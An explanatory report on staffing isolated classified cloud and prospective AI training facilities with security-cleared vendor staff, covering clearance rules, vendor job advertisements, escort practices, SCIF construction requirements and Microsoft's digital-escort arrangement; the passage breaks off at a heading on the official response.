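# Staffing isolated compute facilities with security-cleared vendor personnel

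## Isolated compute facilities and the clearances their staff need

An isolated facility is a data center whose computers have no connection to the internet or any other outside network. US intelligence and defense agencies keep classified data in these facilities. They buy much of the computing from commercial cloud companies, which staff and run data centers for them. A classified region is a group of data centers that a cloud company reserves for Secret or Top Secret government work. Vendor personnel are the companies' employees and subcontractors who work there, and they need a security clearance to work inside unaccompanied. A clearance is the government's finding that it can trust a person with classified information up to a stated level.

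AWS, Amazon's cloud division, advertises "complete physical and network isolation" for its Top Secret cloud, with around-the-clock support from cleared US citizens. Google Cloud's *Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped frequently asked questions* describes an "air-gapped" product, the industry's term for isolated, that runs with no connection to the internet or to Google's own cloud. Oracle's isolated regions do connect to the customer's classified networks, through encryption devices, but those networks count as inside the isolated environment. An isolated facility can therefore serve users hundreds of miles away if they are also on those networks.

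### Why isolation brings the work on site

An ordinary cloud data center has few on-site staff for its size. Its servers stream telemetry, such as temperatures, errors and load, to operations centers elsewhere. Engineers log in remotely to diagnose faults, and updates arrive over the network. The on-site staff mostly swap parts, guard the doors and keep the power and cooling running.

Without the connection, all of that remote work has to happen onsite. According to Oracle's datasheet for its Cloud Isolated Region (2026), update packages arrive through a cross-domain solution (a guarded device that passes approved data between networks of different security levels) or by some route outside the network, and the site's own operations staff deploy them. No data leaves automatically. Oracle stated in an earlier datasheet that only authorized onsite personnel could run a region and that its global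 teams had no access to the data or workloads inside. When software fails, the engineer who wrote it can therefore discuss the problem by phone but cannot examine it directly. Onsite staff have to diagnose the problem, work out which details may leave the building, and apply the fix.

Oracle puts the initial staff at about 50 people, whom the customer or a partner supplies and Oracle trains. The smallest version of the product takes up about 12 square meters of floor. The datasheet doesn't tie the 50 to a particular size, but comparing the two numbers suggests that much of the staffing does not depend on size. Filling one post around the clock takes four or five people, so 50 people cover about ten posts, and a working cloud of any size needs specialists in networks, storage, databases and security. Oracle also expects the number to fall with automation, though it has a commercial interest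 in that forecast. If much of the staffing is indeed fixed, the number of software operators at a very large site need not grow in proportion to its machines, but the site will still need more technicians to repair the additional machines.

"On site" here means inside the security boundary. A software operator can work from a secure room in another city over an encrypted link, but the person who replaces a failed circuit board has to be at the rack.

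### Classification levels, eligibility and access

The US classifies information by the harm its disclosure could do. The eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), the governing federal regulation for companies, defines information as Confidential if its disclosure could reasonably cause damage to national security, Secret if it could cause serious damage, and Top Secret if it could cause "exceptionally grave damage".

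Sensitive compartmented information, or SCI, is intelligence material about sources, methods or analysis that the government restricts to named groups of people. This restriction is added on top of the three clearance levels. TS/SCI, a common label in job advertisements, means a Top Secret clearance with access to some SCI.

Eligibility is the finding that the government may trust a person, while access is permission to see particular material for a particular job. A company may give an employee access only if the employee has eligibility at the right level, has signed a nondisclosure agreement and has a need-to-know, meaning that the work requires that material. A Top Secret clearance therefore does not give its holder access to all Top Secret material.

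The eCFR text of the regulation defines access as "the ability and opportunity to gain knowledge of classified information". A data center technician who has never read a classified document still has access if the job puts a readable screen or a removable drive within reach. The rule also covers contracts whose work requires no classified knowledge, if reasonable physical measures cannot stop the workers from seeing or hearing classified information, so even a cooling mechanic can need a clearance. The alternative is an escort, a cleared person who watches the uncleared worker in person or on screen.

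Eligibility comes at the end of an investigation. The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process* sets out the steps for people whom the intelligence agencies hire directly, and the core of it is the same for vendor personnel:

- The candidate fills in Standard Form 86, a long questionnaire about the candidate's life.
- Investigators check credit and government records and verify jobs, schools and addresses.
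- They interview the candidate, and also friends, neighbors, supervisors and co-workers.
- An official then weighs the results against 13 published criteria, which cover such matters as debt, drugs, criminal conduct, foreign influence and the handling of protected information. This last step, the decision to grant or refuse eligibility, is adjudication.

Some agencies also require a polygraph test, which records breathing, pulse and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The questions may cover crime, illegal drugs, false statements on the security forms, espionage, sabotage and the leaking of classified information. Because agencies' polygraph requirements differ, a person whose clearance satisfies one customer may still have to take a test for another.

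Only US citizens are eligible for security clearances. DCSA's *Security Assurances for Personnel & Facilities* allows one exception, the Limited Access Authorization, which is not itself a clearance. It gives a non-citizen access to material no higher than Secret, for one program, and lapses when the program ends. The eCFR text reserves it for rare cases in which a contract urgently needs the person's unusual skills and no cleared or clearable citizen is readily available. The holder cannot access intelligence information or communications security material, such as the keys for encryption devices. Because the exception does not extend to Top Secret material, the many non-citizens in the US technology workforce cannot be counted as candidates to staff a Top Secret region.

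### Who asks for a clearance and who grants it

People cannot apply for a clearance on their own. A sponsor, either a government agency or a company that already holds a facility clearance, must request it and show that the job requires it. Four parties then share the work of processing the request.

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) sets clearance policy, including the 13 criteria, and its director keeps authority over SCI. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) does most of the investigating. DCSA's *Personnel Vetting (PV)* puts the agency's share of federal clearance decisions at 85 percent and reports more than 2.6 million background investigations in fiscal 2025, including checks for ordinary federal employment as well as clearances. The agency that employs the person, or whose contract a vendor's employee works on, controls access to its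 own programs and decides whether to require a polygraph.

The company's facility security officer, a cleared US citizen on its staff, directs its security measures and checks that each employee's questionnaire is complete. The officer may not use the answers for any other purpose.

Before any of its staff can see classified material, the company itself needs a facility clearance, which applies to the business rather than to a building. Under the eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for this clearance itself. An agency or an already cleared contractor must sponsor it, and the government must have a legitimate need for the company to have access. The company must not be under foreign control to a degree that would endanger the information, and its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official must all hold clearances.

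Two further provisions in the eCFR text affect the planning of a large workforce. First, a company must keep its clearance requests to the minimum that its contracts require, and may not use them "to establish a cache of cleared employees". A cloud company that expects to win a big contract in two years therefore cannot start clearing 500 technicians today. Second, a company may submit requests only for its own employees and consultants, so the firm that services the generators must hold its own facility clearance for its mechanics to hold personal ones. A data center depends on a long list of such firms, many of them small and local.

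SCI work must also be done in an accredited sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), which can be a single room or a whole building. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the construction rules, which ODNI publishes. The walls, floor and ceiling must form an unbroken barrier with enough soundproofing to prevent eavesdropping, and sensors must cover every way in. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if staff leave SCI material out, and within 15 if they lock it in approved containers. People who work in a SCIF must leave their phones outside and can't work from home, which makes it harder to hire engineers who could keep their phones and work from home in other jobs.

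### What a clearance can and cannot assure

A security clearance is a judgment about a person's character and circumstances, based on their past. Investigators look for reasons the person might cause harm deliberately, such as divided loyalties, or debts and secrets that a foreign service could exploit. They also look for signs of carelessness, such as a history of mishandling protected information or misusing computer systems. They don't assess technical skill, so a cleared technician who doesn't know how to configure a network switch can still do a lot of damage by mistake.

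Vetting also misses some people who later betray a trust. In 2013 Edward Snowden, a computer specialist who worked for the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton at a National Security Agency site in Hawaii, gave journalists a large collection of Top Secret documents. In 2022 and 2023 Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who maintained computer networks at an intelligence unit in Massachusetts, posted classified documents on the chat service Discord. Both men held TS/SCI clearances and did technical work on computer systems, the most common kind of work at an isolated facility.

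It is hard to measure how much clearances lower the risk, because people without vetting almost never get the same access, which leaves no group to compare cleared people with. The case for vetting rests on the plausible idea that it turns away applicants with visible warning signs and discourages others from applying.

Besides vetting, the eCFR text requires every cleared company to run an insider threat program, which gathers signs that an employee may do harm "wittingly or unwittingly", and it makes need-to-know a separate test from eligibility. Site planners should likewise treat a clearance as one layer of security and limit what a single cleared person can do alone.

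### Why AI developers now face the same question

These rules were developed to protect government secrets. AI developers turned to them because they feared that a foreign state would steal a model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. In 2024 the research organization RAND proposed five levels of security for such companies. SecurityWeek reported that, according to the study, it was not currently feasible to protect a model that interacts with the internet against the most capable attackers. RAND thought some remedies, including completely isolated networks, might take five years to put in place.

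The draft by Thiergart and colleagues attempts to specify the fifth level. It comes from a nonprofit task force, with contributions from security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. The draft puts the development, training and internal use of the most sensitive models on an air-gapped network, in buildings that follow a subset of the SCIF rules. Only people in the highest of five vetting tiers may enter the protected areas unescorted, and two of them must be present at all times. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The U.S. Intelligence Community quotes nine to twelve months for its own hiring process.

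A company would run those five tiers itself, in place of government clearances. The task force considers it an open question whether private vetting can be good enough against a hostile state or whether the government has to take part.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the argument from weights to research ideas, and concludes that guarding them against highly capable states could require isolated facilities and intensive personnel vetting. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, lists people and facilities among the five areas that need work in its proposal for reaching the fifth level.

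DiMolfetta (2026), in *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI*, reported a June directive for agencies to guard frontier models and the data centers that power them. In July, the standards agency NIST released a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026). The law firm Wiley, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), traces the draft to the administration's call for technical standards for high-security AI data centers. These documents make staffing a training cluster with cleared people a case worth planning for, although none of them requires it.

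AI companies are also recruiting from the security-cleared workforce. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in the first ten months or so of 2026, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that some of Anthropic's recruits came from the intelligence agencies to watch for risks among its own staff. The worry about insiders is no longer hypothetical for these companies. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI's insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) covers an alleged attempt to make secret recordings at OpenAI. Hiring a few dozen people hardly reduces the supply of cleared workers, but staffing a training cluster might.

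The largest AI sites now planned are gigawatt clusters, campuses that draw about one gigawatt of electric power, roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. If one of them had to run under the rules for a Top Secret region, every post not under escort would need a cleared US citizen. Whether the operator could find enough cleared people to run and maintain the campus depends on how many workers it needs, how many of their posts require a clearance, and how many cleared electricians, technicians and engineers are available. It also depends on the law, because a company that trains a commercial model and holds no classified contract has no sponsor, and without one it cannot clear any employees.

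## How cloud vendors staff their classified regions

Cloud vendors publish little about the people who run their classified regions, so their job advertisements are the best public evidence of what each post involves and which clearance it needs. The advertisements are weaker evidence of who holds the jobs, since a vendor may compromise on the advertised requirements when candidates are scarce.

Almost every hands-on job at Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle requires a TS/SCI clearance, usually with a polygraph. The vendors differ mostly on whether new hires must already hold that clearance when they start.

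### Power and cooling technicians

Critical facilities technicians look after the equipment that powers and cools the servers. Amazon's *Data Center Critical Facilities Technician, ADC InfraOps DCEO* lists diesel generators, switchgear, backup batteries, pumps and air handlers. The technician takes daily readings of temperatures, voltages and currents, works 12-hour shifts and supervises the contractors who service the equipment. Amazon requires US citizenship and an active TS/SCI clearance with polygraph from the first day.

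The technician who maintains the generators also replaces power strips and transfer switches in the server racks. This work is within arm's reach of machines that hold classified data, so it can count as access under the federal rule.

Microsoft asks for the same clearance from a senior technician in San Antonio, who has to solve complex problems without an outside connection or a phone and escort uncleared vendors. Google's *Data Center Technician, Critical Infrastructure, Public Sector* (2025) sets the same clearance requirement for a post in Reston, Virginia.

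Amazon worded its clearance requirement more loosely for a regional manager over such technicians. The manager must "obtain and maintain" TS/SCI with polygraph, but the basic qualifications don't include a current clearance. Amazon may therefore be willing to sponsor someone from outside the cleared workforce.

### Hardware technicians

Hardware technicians install racks, run cables, trace faults and replace failed parts. A drive removed from a broken server can still hold data, so few other jobs involve such direct physical contact with classified information.

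The technical requirements are low compared with the security requirements. Microsoft accepts a high school diploma and one year of experience supporting IT equipment, but it requires an active TS/SCI clearance with a polygraph. It also verifies citizenship and repeats its own background check every two years, in addition to the government's vetting. Oracle wants its technicians to have a full-scope polygraph, which covers personal conduct as well as espionage.

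Some less obvious jobs also need clearances. In May 2026, *Top Secret / SCI Clearance Jobs at Amazon* on ClearanceJobs, a job board for people with clearances, included a health and safety manager and a technician who disposes of old equipment. The same board's *Unspecified Clearance Jobs at Microsoft Corporation* included a Top Secret-level logistics technician who handles incoming and outgoing goods.

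### Network engineers

Amazon's *Data Center Infrastructure and Network Operations* describes engineers who run the links within data centers, between them, and to customers' networks. They also maintain the links that operators in secure rooms elsewhere use to reach a region. A network engineer can redirect a whole site's traffic from a keyboard, so they could do more damage than a technician working on one rack.

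Amazon's description of the job calls for "a cleared professional" without specifying a clearance level. ClearanceJobs listed an Amazon network design manager job at the TS/SCI level. Oracle warns applicants for its network jobs that they will not work ordinary office hours.

### Software operations engineers

Software operations engineers keep the cloud's programs working. Amazon's *AWS Dedicated Cloud Engineer, Region Reliability Engineering* covers a team that installs new software versions, maintains the host machines and rotates credentials (the passwords and keys programs use to identify themselves). The engineers work in secure facilities and take turns on call. Amazon asks for only a year of experience with Linux or a similar operating system, plus an active TS/SCI clearance with polygraph.

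Oracle's equivalent team installs code and maintains hardware and software. Oracle's *Cloud Operations Manager*, an advertisement for its night-shift leader, requires US citizenship and the same clearance. Google asks its deployment engineers for an active TS/SCI clearance and a willingness to take a polygraph. These engineers configure firewalls, storage and the devices that guard encryption keys.

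Amazon also has a separate center that monitors power and cooling alarms across its isolated sites day and night. It requires an active TS/SCI clearance with polygraph for a specialist who trains and supports the center's engineers.

### Security officers and guards

Security officers manage clearances, secure rooms and encryption keys. ClearanceJobs' *Microsoft Corporation Jobs* listed an opening for a senior industrial security specialist who also serves as communications security officer, which required a Top Secret clearance with a polygraph. Microsoft has also sought a regional security operations manager who has passed a polygraph. AWS puts the physical security of its classified regions under the director who runs their data centers.

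None of these advertisements lists the clearance an ordinary guard needs. Cloud companies often hire security firms to provide guards, and those firms do their own recruiting. The clearance needed probably depends on where the guard works. A guard at the outer fence sees nothing classified, but one who answers an alarm inside a SCIF at night may walk past classified material that staff have left out.

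### Active clearance or sponsorship

Amazon's usual terms for technicians and operators are the strictest. Its *Data Center Technician* posting lists an active TS/SCI clearance with polygraph as a basic qualification, and an Amazon advertisement on AbilityLinks with a September 2026 deadline had the same requirement. By hiring people who are already cleared, Amazon avoids the wait for an investigation and the risk that it ends in refusal.

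The hiring pool is very small because applicants must be citizens with the right skills who are willing to work near the site and have already passed a polygraph. Most people who qualify probably work for an agency, the military or another contractor, so a vendor's new hire tends to leave a vacancy elsewhere.

Some job advertisements are open to people who hold a Top Secret clearance but have never needed a polygraph. For the launch team at a new site in Stafford, Virginia, AWS required an active Top Secret clearance with SCI eligibility, and left the polygraph until after the start date. For a *Critical Environment Technician* to work on power and cooling in Manassas, Virginia, Microsoft accepts an active Top Secret clearance if the applicant is willing to upgrade it.

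The vendor has to wait for a new hire's polygraph and the customer's approval, and may have to find the person other work meanwhile. The employee also takes a risk. Microsoft warns that failure to obtain the clearance can lead to dismissal, so someone could leave a secure job and then lose the new one because of the polygraph.

Sponsoring someone with no clearance opens the pool to any eligible citizen with the skills. It also takes the longest, nine months to a year if the intelligence agencies' own hiring is a guide. There is little sign that vendors do this for hands-on posts, although Amazon's careers page invites "cleared and clearable professionals". In its posting for *Data Center Technician, Deployment and Support, Public Sector*, Google first accepts applicants who are "eligible to obtain" TS/SCI with polygraph, but then lists an active one under minimum qualifications. An applicant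 without a clearance would probably not get past the first screening.

Even a fully cleared hire may need further approval. Amazon and Google require staff to obtain a matching clearance for each agency whose work they do. A technician who works on one agency's systems may therefore be unable to cover a shift on another's.

### What the vendors have published about their staff

Amazon and Oracle make the most explicit public promises about staffing. Both promise round-the-clock support from cleared US citizens. Oracle (2024) adds that its own employees staff its National Security Regions and hold "the highest levels" of clearance. They run the regions from dedicated operations centers, with separate ticketing systems on the classified networks.

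Microsoft states in its job advertisements that it will verify citizenship and clearance before making an offer. Its *Data Center Technician* advertisement requires 12-hour shifts that may fall on nights, weekends and holidays, which suggests, but does not confirm, round-the-clock staffing.

Google's marketing contains less about staff. Palmer's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* describes the encryption, hardware checks and security monitoring of the company's isolated cloud, but not the clearance, citizenship or working hours of its operators. Google's job advertisements list TS/SCI requirements and night and weekend shifts. Agencies can also manage the infrastructure themselves, so some of the operators may not be Google employees.

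None of these documents gives a headcount for a classified region. The closest is Oracle's figure of about 50 initial staff for its isolated product. Vacancy counts are a poor substitute. In May 2026, ClearanceJobs listed 148 TS/SCI vacancies at Amazon and 193 cleared vacancies at Microsoft, but both lists mix data center work with sales and consulting. Only seven of the first 20 Amazon vacancies were for running data centers. Some entries were identical and could be duplicates or separate openings.

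AWS has two Top Secret regions more than 1,000 miles apart, each with several availability zones in separate buildings, so it must have at least four buildings. If each building keeps two hardware technicians and two power and cooling technicians on duty at all times, and each post takes four or five people to cover, the four buildings would need roughly 64 to 80 technicians. The real number is probably higher, because a region may have more buildings and a large building needs more than two people per trade.

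Even an official count of Microsoft's employees would leave out workers employed by its outside service providers and the landlords of its leased buildings, who may also need clearances or escorts. Microsoft's *Senior Director of Data Center Operations* role includes overseeing these providers and landlords.

### How outside developers and cleared operators share the software work

The cleared teams can stay fairly small because they don't write most of the software. Oracle sells its classified regions as identical to its commercial ones, with the same services, so it has little reason to write the software twice. No vendor says how much of the code uncleared people write, but if the services really are the same, they must write most of it.

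Developers write and test each new version on unclassified systems. After a controlled transfer into the classified network, cleared operators install it, fix the faults they can and refer the rest to the developers.

Some staff work both inside the classified regions and with people outside them. AWS advertised for an engineer with a TS/SCI clearance and polygraph to help outside software companies bring their products into its classified regions. The engineer would also help AI developers package and test their models, and report missing features to the AWS teams responsible for them. Oracle expects the operators of its classified regions to work with "engineering teams around the globe".

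This arrangement requires fewer cleared staff because one group of operators can run services built by many development teams. In a hypothetical case with 20 services and 30 developers for each, 600 people would write the code, but a shared team of 40 could perhaps install and monitor it all, and only those 40 would need clearances. Amazon's reliability team similarly standardizes routine tasks so that its engineers can perform them across many services and regions.

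Some developers work closer to the classified work. Oracle required citizenship for a national security database team but called a TS/SCI clearance only "an advantage". Such a team can build software for classified customers without seeing their data.

This arrangement slows repairs because the developers can't examine a fault directly. According to Amazon's advertisement for its alarm center, getting operational data out takes extra controls and customer approvals, and the center can't directly use the company's commercial tools. The developers have to reproduce the fault outside and send a fix back through the transfer.

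The four vendors' documents don't give the length of the delay, but it grows with every failed attempt. If each round trip takes two days and the third fix works, the repair takes six days. A developer with a direct connection might try all three fixes in an afternoon. Vendors can shorten the delay by hiring operators who can debug the code themselves, though people who have that skill and have passed a polygraph are harder to find.

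The split also limits what the operators' clearances can protect against. The operators install software written by developers without clearances, so a malicious developer could plant harmful code without entering the site. The vendor has to catch that by checking the code. Google, for instance, follows a published framework for guarding against tampering in the software supply chain.

An AI training cluster would probably gain less from this arrangement than an ordinary cloud does. Cloud software is mature and much the same everywhere, while researchers often change training code from one experiment to the next and need to see the results. Research would slow if they had to work from outside the facility, but bringing them inside would add many cleared posts.

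### Recruitment and pay

Former service members are an obvious group to recruit, since many leave the military with a clearance and technical training. Microsoft has advertised data center work on RecruitMilitary, and Google has done so on the veterans' job board Hiring Our Heroes. Amazon accepts military experience in place of a degree for some technician posts.

Amazon's *Data Center Technician, ADC InfraOps DCO* (2025) also offers paid classroom and on-the-job training to candidates who already hold a Top Secret clearance with polygraph but lack the technical skills. This makes sense if technical training takes less time than getting a clearance. A planner can therefore count cleared people from outside the data center trade as possible recruits.

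Cloud vendors also recruit contractors' employees, many of whom work on contracts that end after a few years. Amazon's careers page quotes a facility manager who wanted to keep his clearance but not move "from contract to contract". Amazon also offers sign-on payments at Stafford but doesn't state the amount.

Advertised base pay for hardware technicians varies widely. Microsoft posted $26.92 to $47.60 an hour for most of the country, or about $56,000 to $99,000 a year for a 40-hour week. Amazon offered $30 to $54 an hour at Stafford, and Oracle offered $68,300 to $141,200 a year. Google's range of $105,000 to $151,000 starts above the top of Microsoft's, but Google wanted four years of experience and up to 50 percent travel. Advertised pay is higher for software operators. Amazon posted $105,200 to $188,200 for its reliability engineers, and Microsoft posted $119,800 to $234,700 for senior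 reliability engineers.

These ranges don't show how much extra a clearance earns, because they don't compare cleared and uncleared people in the same job and city. Microsoft advertises about the same range for power and cooling jobs, $33 to $62 an hour including the most expensive cities, whether applicants need a polygraph at the start or can take one later. If Microsoft pays more for a completed polygraph, it does so within that range or through bonuses, so a planner who budgets from advertised base pay could underestimate the cost of hiring cleared staff.

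### Which posts need a clearance

The table gives the clearances from the advertisements. Its last column is mostly a judgment based on the duties of each post.

| Post | Clearance vendors ask for | Could an uncleared person do the work under supervision? |
|---|---|---|
| Power and cooling technician | TS/SCI with polygraph; Microsoft accepts Top Secret at the start for some posts | Yes for servicing and repairs, which escorted vendors could do; impractical for the permanent shift |
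| Hardware technician | TS/SCI with polygraph; AWS left the polygraph until later at Stafford | Possibly for installing new, empty racks; a poor fit for work on machines that hold data |
| Logistics technician | Top Secret at Microsoft | Yes for deliveries; risky for equipment leaving the site |
| Network engineer | Often only "cleared"; TS/SCI for an Amazon design manager | Possibly for laying cable; a poor fit for configuring the network |
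| Software operations engineer | TS/SCI with polygraph; Google accepts TS/SCI before the polygraph | Only if the supervisor understands every command |
| Alarm center specialist | TS/SCI with polygraph at Amazon | Impractical, because the work is continuous |
| Security officer | Top Secret with polygraph at Microsoft | No; the facility security officer must hold a clearance |
| Guard | Not stated | Yes at the outer fence; doubtful inside secure rooms |
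| Outside software developer | Usually none; citizenship for one Oracle team | Needs no escort, because the work takes place outside |

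## Using workers who are not cleared

A site does not have to clear everyone who works there. Escorts can watch temporary workers, such as builders, manufacturers' repair engineers and emergency plumbers. Microsoft also used escorts to watch software experts abroad, and the results led to a change in the law.

### Construction crews

The US standard for building SCIFs is Intelligence Community Directive 705 (ICD 705). The detailed rules are in the National Counterintelligence and Security Center's *Technical Specifications for Construction and Management of Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities* (2021). This version still applies but a revision is coming, according to *ICD 705 POA&M Rescission*, a note by the property firm Cushman & Wakefield on a May 2026 government memo.

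Before anyone awards a building contract, a site security manager must write a construction security plan. The accrediting official, who later decides whether the finished rooms qualify as a SCIF, must approve the plan. It sets out who may enter the site, how guards or managers check them, and how the builders protect the drawings. The manager inspects the site during the work and has three business days to report any breach.

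The specifications set fairly loose requirements for workers at sites inside the United States. They recommend using US companies with US citizen workers, but also allow permanent residents and certain other protected groups, such as refugees, if the accrediting official adds safeguards. They do not generally require builders to be cleared, and they suggest ordinary controls such as identity checks, random searches and vehicle inspections.

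The rules for sites abroad are much stricter. Construction surveillance technicians, who hold Top Secret clearances and know the building trades, watch uncleared workers for attempts to hide listening devices in the structure. Cleared American guards control the gates, search people and vehicles, and keep out prohibited items. Only cleared Americans may do the finish work, such as closing up walls, unless the accrediting official allows alternatives. *ICS 705-1*, the standard that the specifications implement, requires the technicians only outside the United States, and only if the builders are not cleared, but an accrediting official can ask for them at a US site.

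The overseas rules also cover materials. Cleared citizens may pick general building supplies for the SCIF at random from a larger shipment, so that a supplier can't predict which pieces will end up inside. They may take up to 35 percent of the shipment this way in countries with a low or medium technical threat, and 25 percent elsewhere, unless they can inspect each item. Materials that they can't inspect must be shipped securely or bought at random off a shop's shelves. If a courier loses sight of an escorted shipment, the builders can't use its materials in the SCIF. Cleared staff keep approved materials in a locked store until the builders need them.

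The planner of a US site can therefore assume that most builders will need neither clearances nor escorts while the building holds nothing classified. This matters a great deal for a gigawatt campus, which needs a very large construction crew. But a foreign intelligence service could still try to place a worker with legal residence and a clean record on the crew. A site that expects such an attempt can hire surveillance technicians even if the rules don't require them.

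The advantage shrinks if the campus opens in stages, because builders then work beside halls that already hold classified data. For renovations, the specifications require barriers that keep builders away from areas in use. The overseas chapter waives the requirement for SCI-cleared escorts where such a barrier exists. A solid wall and a separate gate for each unfinished hall could therefore greatly reduce the number of escorts needed.

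### How many escorts a crew needs

The National Counterintelligence and Security Center sets no fixed ratio of escorts to uncleared people in a working SCIF. The SCIF's security officer decides case by case. Some agencies do publish limits for their own buildings:

- The Department of Energy's *Escort Procedures for Visitors* (2024) allows five visitors per escort at its headquarters, but only three in security areas.
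- The Sixteenth Air Force's *Facility Escort Program* (2026) allows five people per escort in two buildings with SCIF space in San Antonio, Texas.
- Administrative judge Stinson (2021), in *Appeals of ECC International LLC*, describes a US Army project in South Korea that required one surveillance technician for every five to ten laborers, depending on the task.

For a crew of 40, these limits give the following minimums.

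| Rule | Workers per escort or watcher | Needed for a crew of 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, ordinary areas | 5 | 8 |
| Department of Energy, security areas | 3 | 14 |
| Sixteenth Air Force | 5 | 8 |
| Army project in South Korea | 5 to 10 | 4 to 8 |

The number of escorts actually needed depends on where people work. The Department of Energy calls for additional escorts if visitors need to go in different directions. If the 40 workers are electricians who split into pairs across 20 rooms, they need 20 escorts. Long hours also increase the number of escorts needed. Filling eight escort positions 12 hours a day, seven days a week, takes 672 hours a week, or 17 people on 40-hour weeks before anyone takes leave.

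Escorting saves the most clearances when a large group works in one place. A single repair engineer needs their own escort, so the site avoids waiting for a clearance but still uses a cleared person's time.

The Sixteenth Air Force employs permanent civilian escorts for the shared areas of its buildings and drafts others from the units that work there. Project managers must give 30 days' notice. Each unit's quota depends on how many cleared staff it has in the lower grades. The rule doesn't require escorts to know the trade of the workers they watch, and they may read on duty if they keep the workers in sight and under control. This kind of escorting may be enough to stop someone from wandering into the wrong room, but it won't reveal subtle sabotage.

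Contracts also need to specify who supplies the escorts. On the South Korean project, the Army promised one guard and one surveillance technician, and the builder had to hire the rest. The builder later claimed $961,533, arguing that the government had failed to provide those two people, and a further $388,495 over an alleged change in the monitoring. Stinson denied both claims.

### Repair engineers

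Equipment makers often send their own engineers to repair complex machines. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center prefers maintenance staff who already have SCI access. If the engineer doesn't, the visit goes roughly as follows:

1. The site checks the engineer's government identification and logs the person's name, employer, citizenship and reason for the visit.
2. Staff sanitize the area, which means that they put away classified papers, clear or cover screens and stop classified conversations. A light or sign warns everyone nearby that an uncleared person is present.
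3. An escort, whom the security officer has briefed, keeps the engineer under observation for the whole visit.
4. The site inspects the engineer's tools. Diagnostic computers need particular care, because they can copy data from the machine they test. The specifications require the site to keep such equipment under control inside the SCIF and to prevent classified data from moving onto it.
5. The site keeps any failed part that can store data.

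An older Defense Department rule requires an escort even for an engineer who holds a clearance, unless the engineer also has authorized access to both the computing facility and the system. STIG Viewer's *PRMP-2 Maintenance Personnel* reproduces the rule.

The specifications' rule on failed parts covers office equipment such as copiers and classified fax machines. It requires staff to erase volatile memory, which loses its contents without power, and to remove disks and other permanent storage for destruction. The same logic applies to servers. A site that destroys its failed drives can't return them for warranty replacement or diagnosis, so it has to negotiate purchase terms that let it keep them.

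It is less clear whether AI hardware can leave the site. An accelerator's main memory is volatile, but the board also has small chips that permanently store firmware, the software built into the device. Accelerators are expensive, so a site that can't return any of them could face a large bill. Before the first failure, the site's security officer should agree with the customer and the manufacturer on which parts may leave and how they must be treated first.

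### Emergency trades

Under the specifications, sites are to admit emergency personnel, such as firefighters and paramedics, and their equipment without waiting for a background check, and to escort them as far as is practical. Responders who see classified information sign a statement about the accidental disclosure when feasible. Every SCIF needs an emergency plan that covers admitting responders, and the staff must practice it at least once a year.

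A burst pipe or a failed chiller is a more common problem. The mechanic who comes at 3 a.m. needs an escort like any other uncleared visitor, and there is usually time to find one if someone is on call. At the Sixteenth Air Force, an evening escort with no scheduled work stays on call until 6 a.m. A data center with cleared technicians on every shift could use one of them as the escort instead, but that technician couldn't make other repairs during the emergency. Sites with small night shifts should have a second person on call.

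### Remote software experts and Microsoft's digital escorts

In July 2025 ProPublica reported that Microsoft had used engineers in China for nearly a decade to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens, US nationals or permanent residents. To meet this requirement, Microsoft had "digital escorts", US citizens with security clearances, carry out the foreign engineers' instructions.

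The systems were sensitive but not classified. They held data at Impact Levels 4 and 5 on the department's scale, including material that directly supports military operations. The Defense Information Systems Agency, the department's IT agency, confirmed that escorts worked in "select unclassified environments". ProPublica couldn't determine whether other cloud companies used the same method. Amazon and Google declined to comment on the record, and Oracle didn't respond.

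In a typical session, an engineer in China took on a support request and met an escort on Microsoft Teams. The engineer briefly described the job, such as a firewall update or a bug fix, and sent the commands, which the escort copied and pasted into the federal cloud.

Many escorts could not judge the commands they were pasting. "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell," one escort told ProPublica. Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, advertised an escort job at $18 an hour that mainly required a Secret clearance and listed technical skills only as preferred. The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China.

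Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, described the escorts as "somewhat technically proficient". Their main task was to stop engineers from viewing passwords or customer data. Erickson said that if an engineer gave a malicious script a harmless name, the escorts would not know it was malicious. In his view, escorting provided a recording and a witness, and an escort who became suspicious could end the session.

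Microsoft defended the arrangement as consistent with government requirements. The company said its foreign staff had no direct access to customer data or systems, and that escorts received training on protecting data and on the specific commands they used. It also pointed to an internal approval process called Lockbox and automated code reviews. Insight Global said it tested candidates' technical skills and trained those it hired. Pradeep Nair, a former Microsoft vice president who helped develop the idea, said audit logs and other safeguards left minimal risk.

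Indy Crowley, who made Microsoft's case to federal officials, argued that the government already bought software from companies such as IBM without knowing whether only US citizens had written it, and that it had no reason to treat the cloud differently. Crowley also said that hiring US citizens to do all the maintenance would have made the move to the cloud too expensive for the government.

The comparison is partly fair, since uncleared developers probably write most of the software in classified regions too. But a vendor can test a finished product for weeks before installing it, while an escort may have only minutes to consider a command. Logs help investigators afterwards. The escort who spoke to ProPublica expected that someone would catch a malicious update, but didn't know whether that would happen before it did damage. ProPublica did not identify an attack by an escorted engineer,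 and wrote that it was difficult to know whether one had ever happened.

What the government knew about the arrangement is also in dispute. Microsoft said it had described the escort model in its authorization documents. In August 2025 ProPublica reported that it had obtained a Microsoft security plan that did not mention the company's operations in China or foreign engineers.

### The official response

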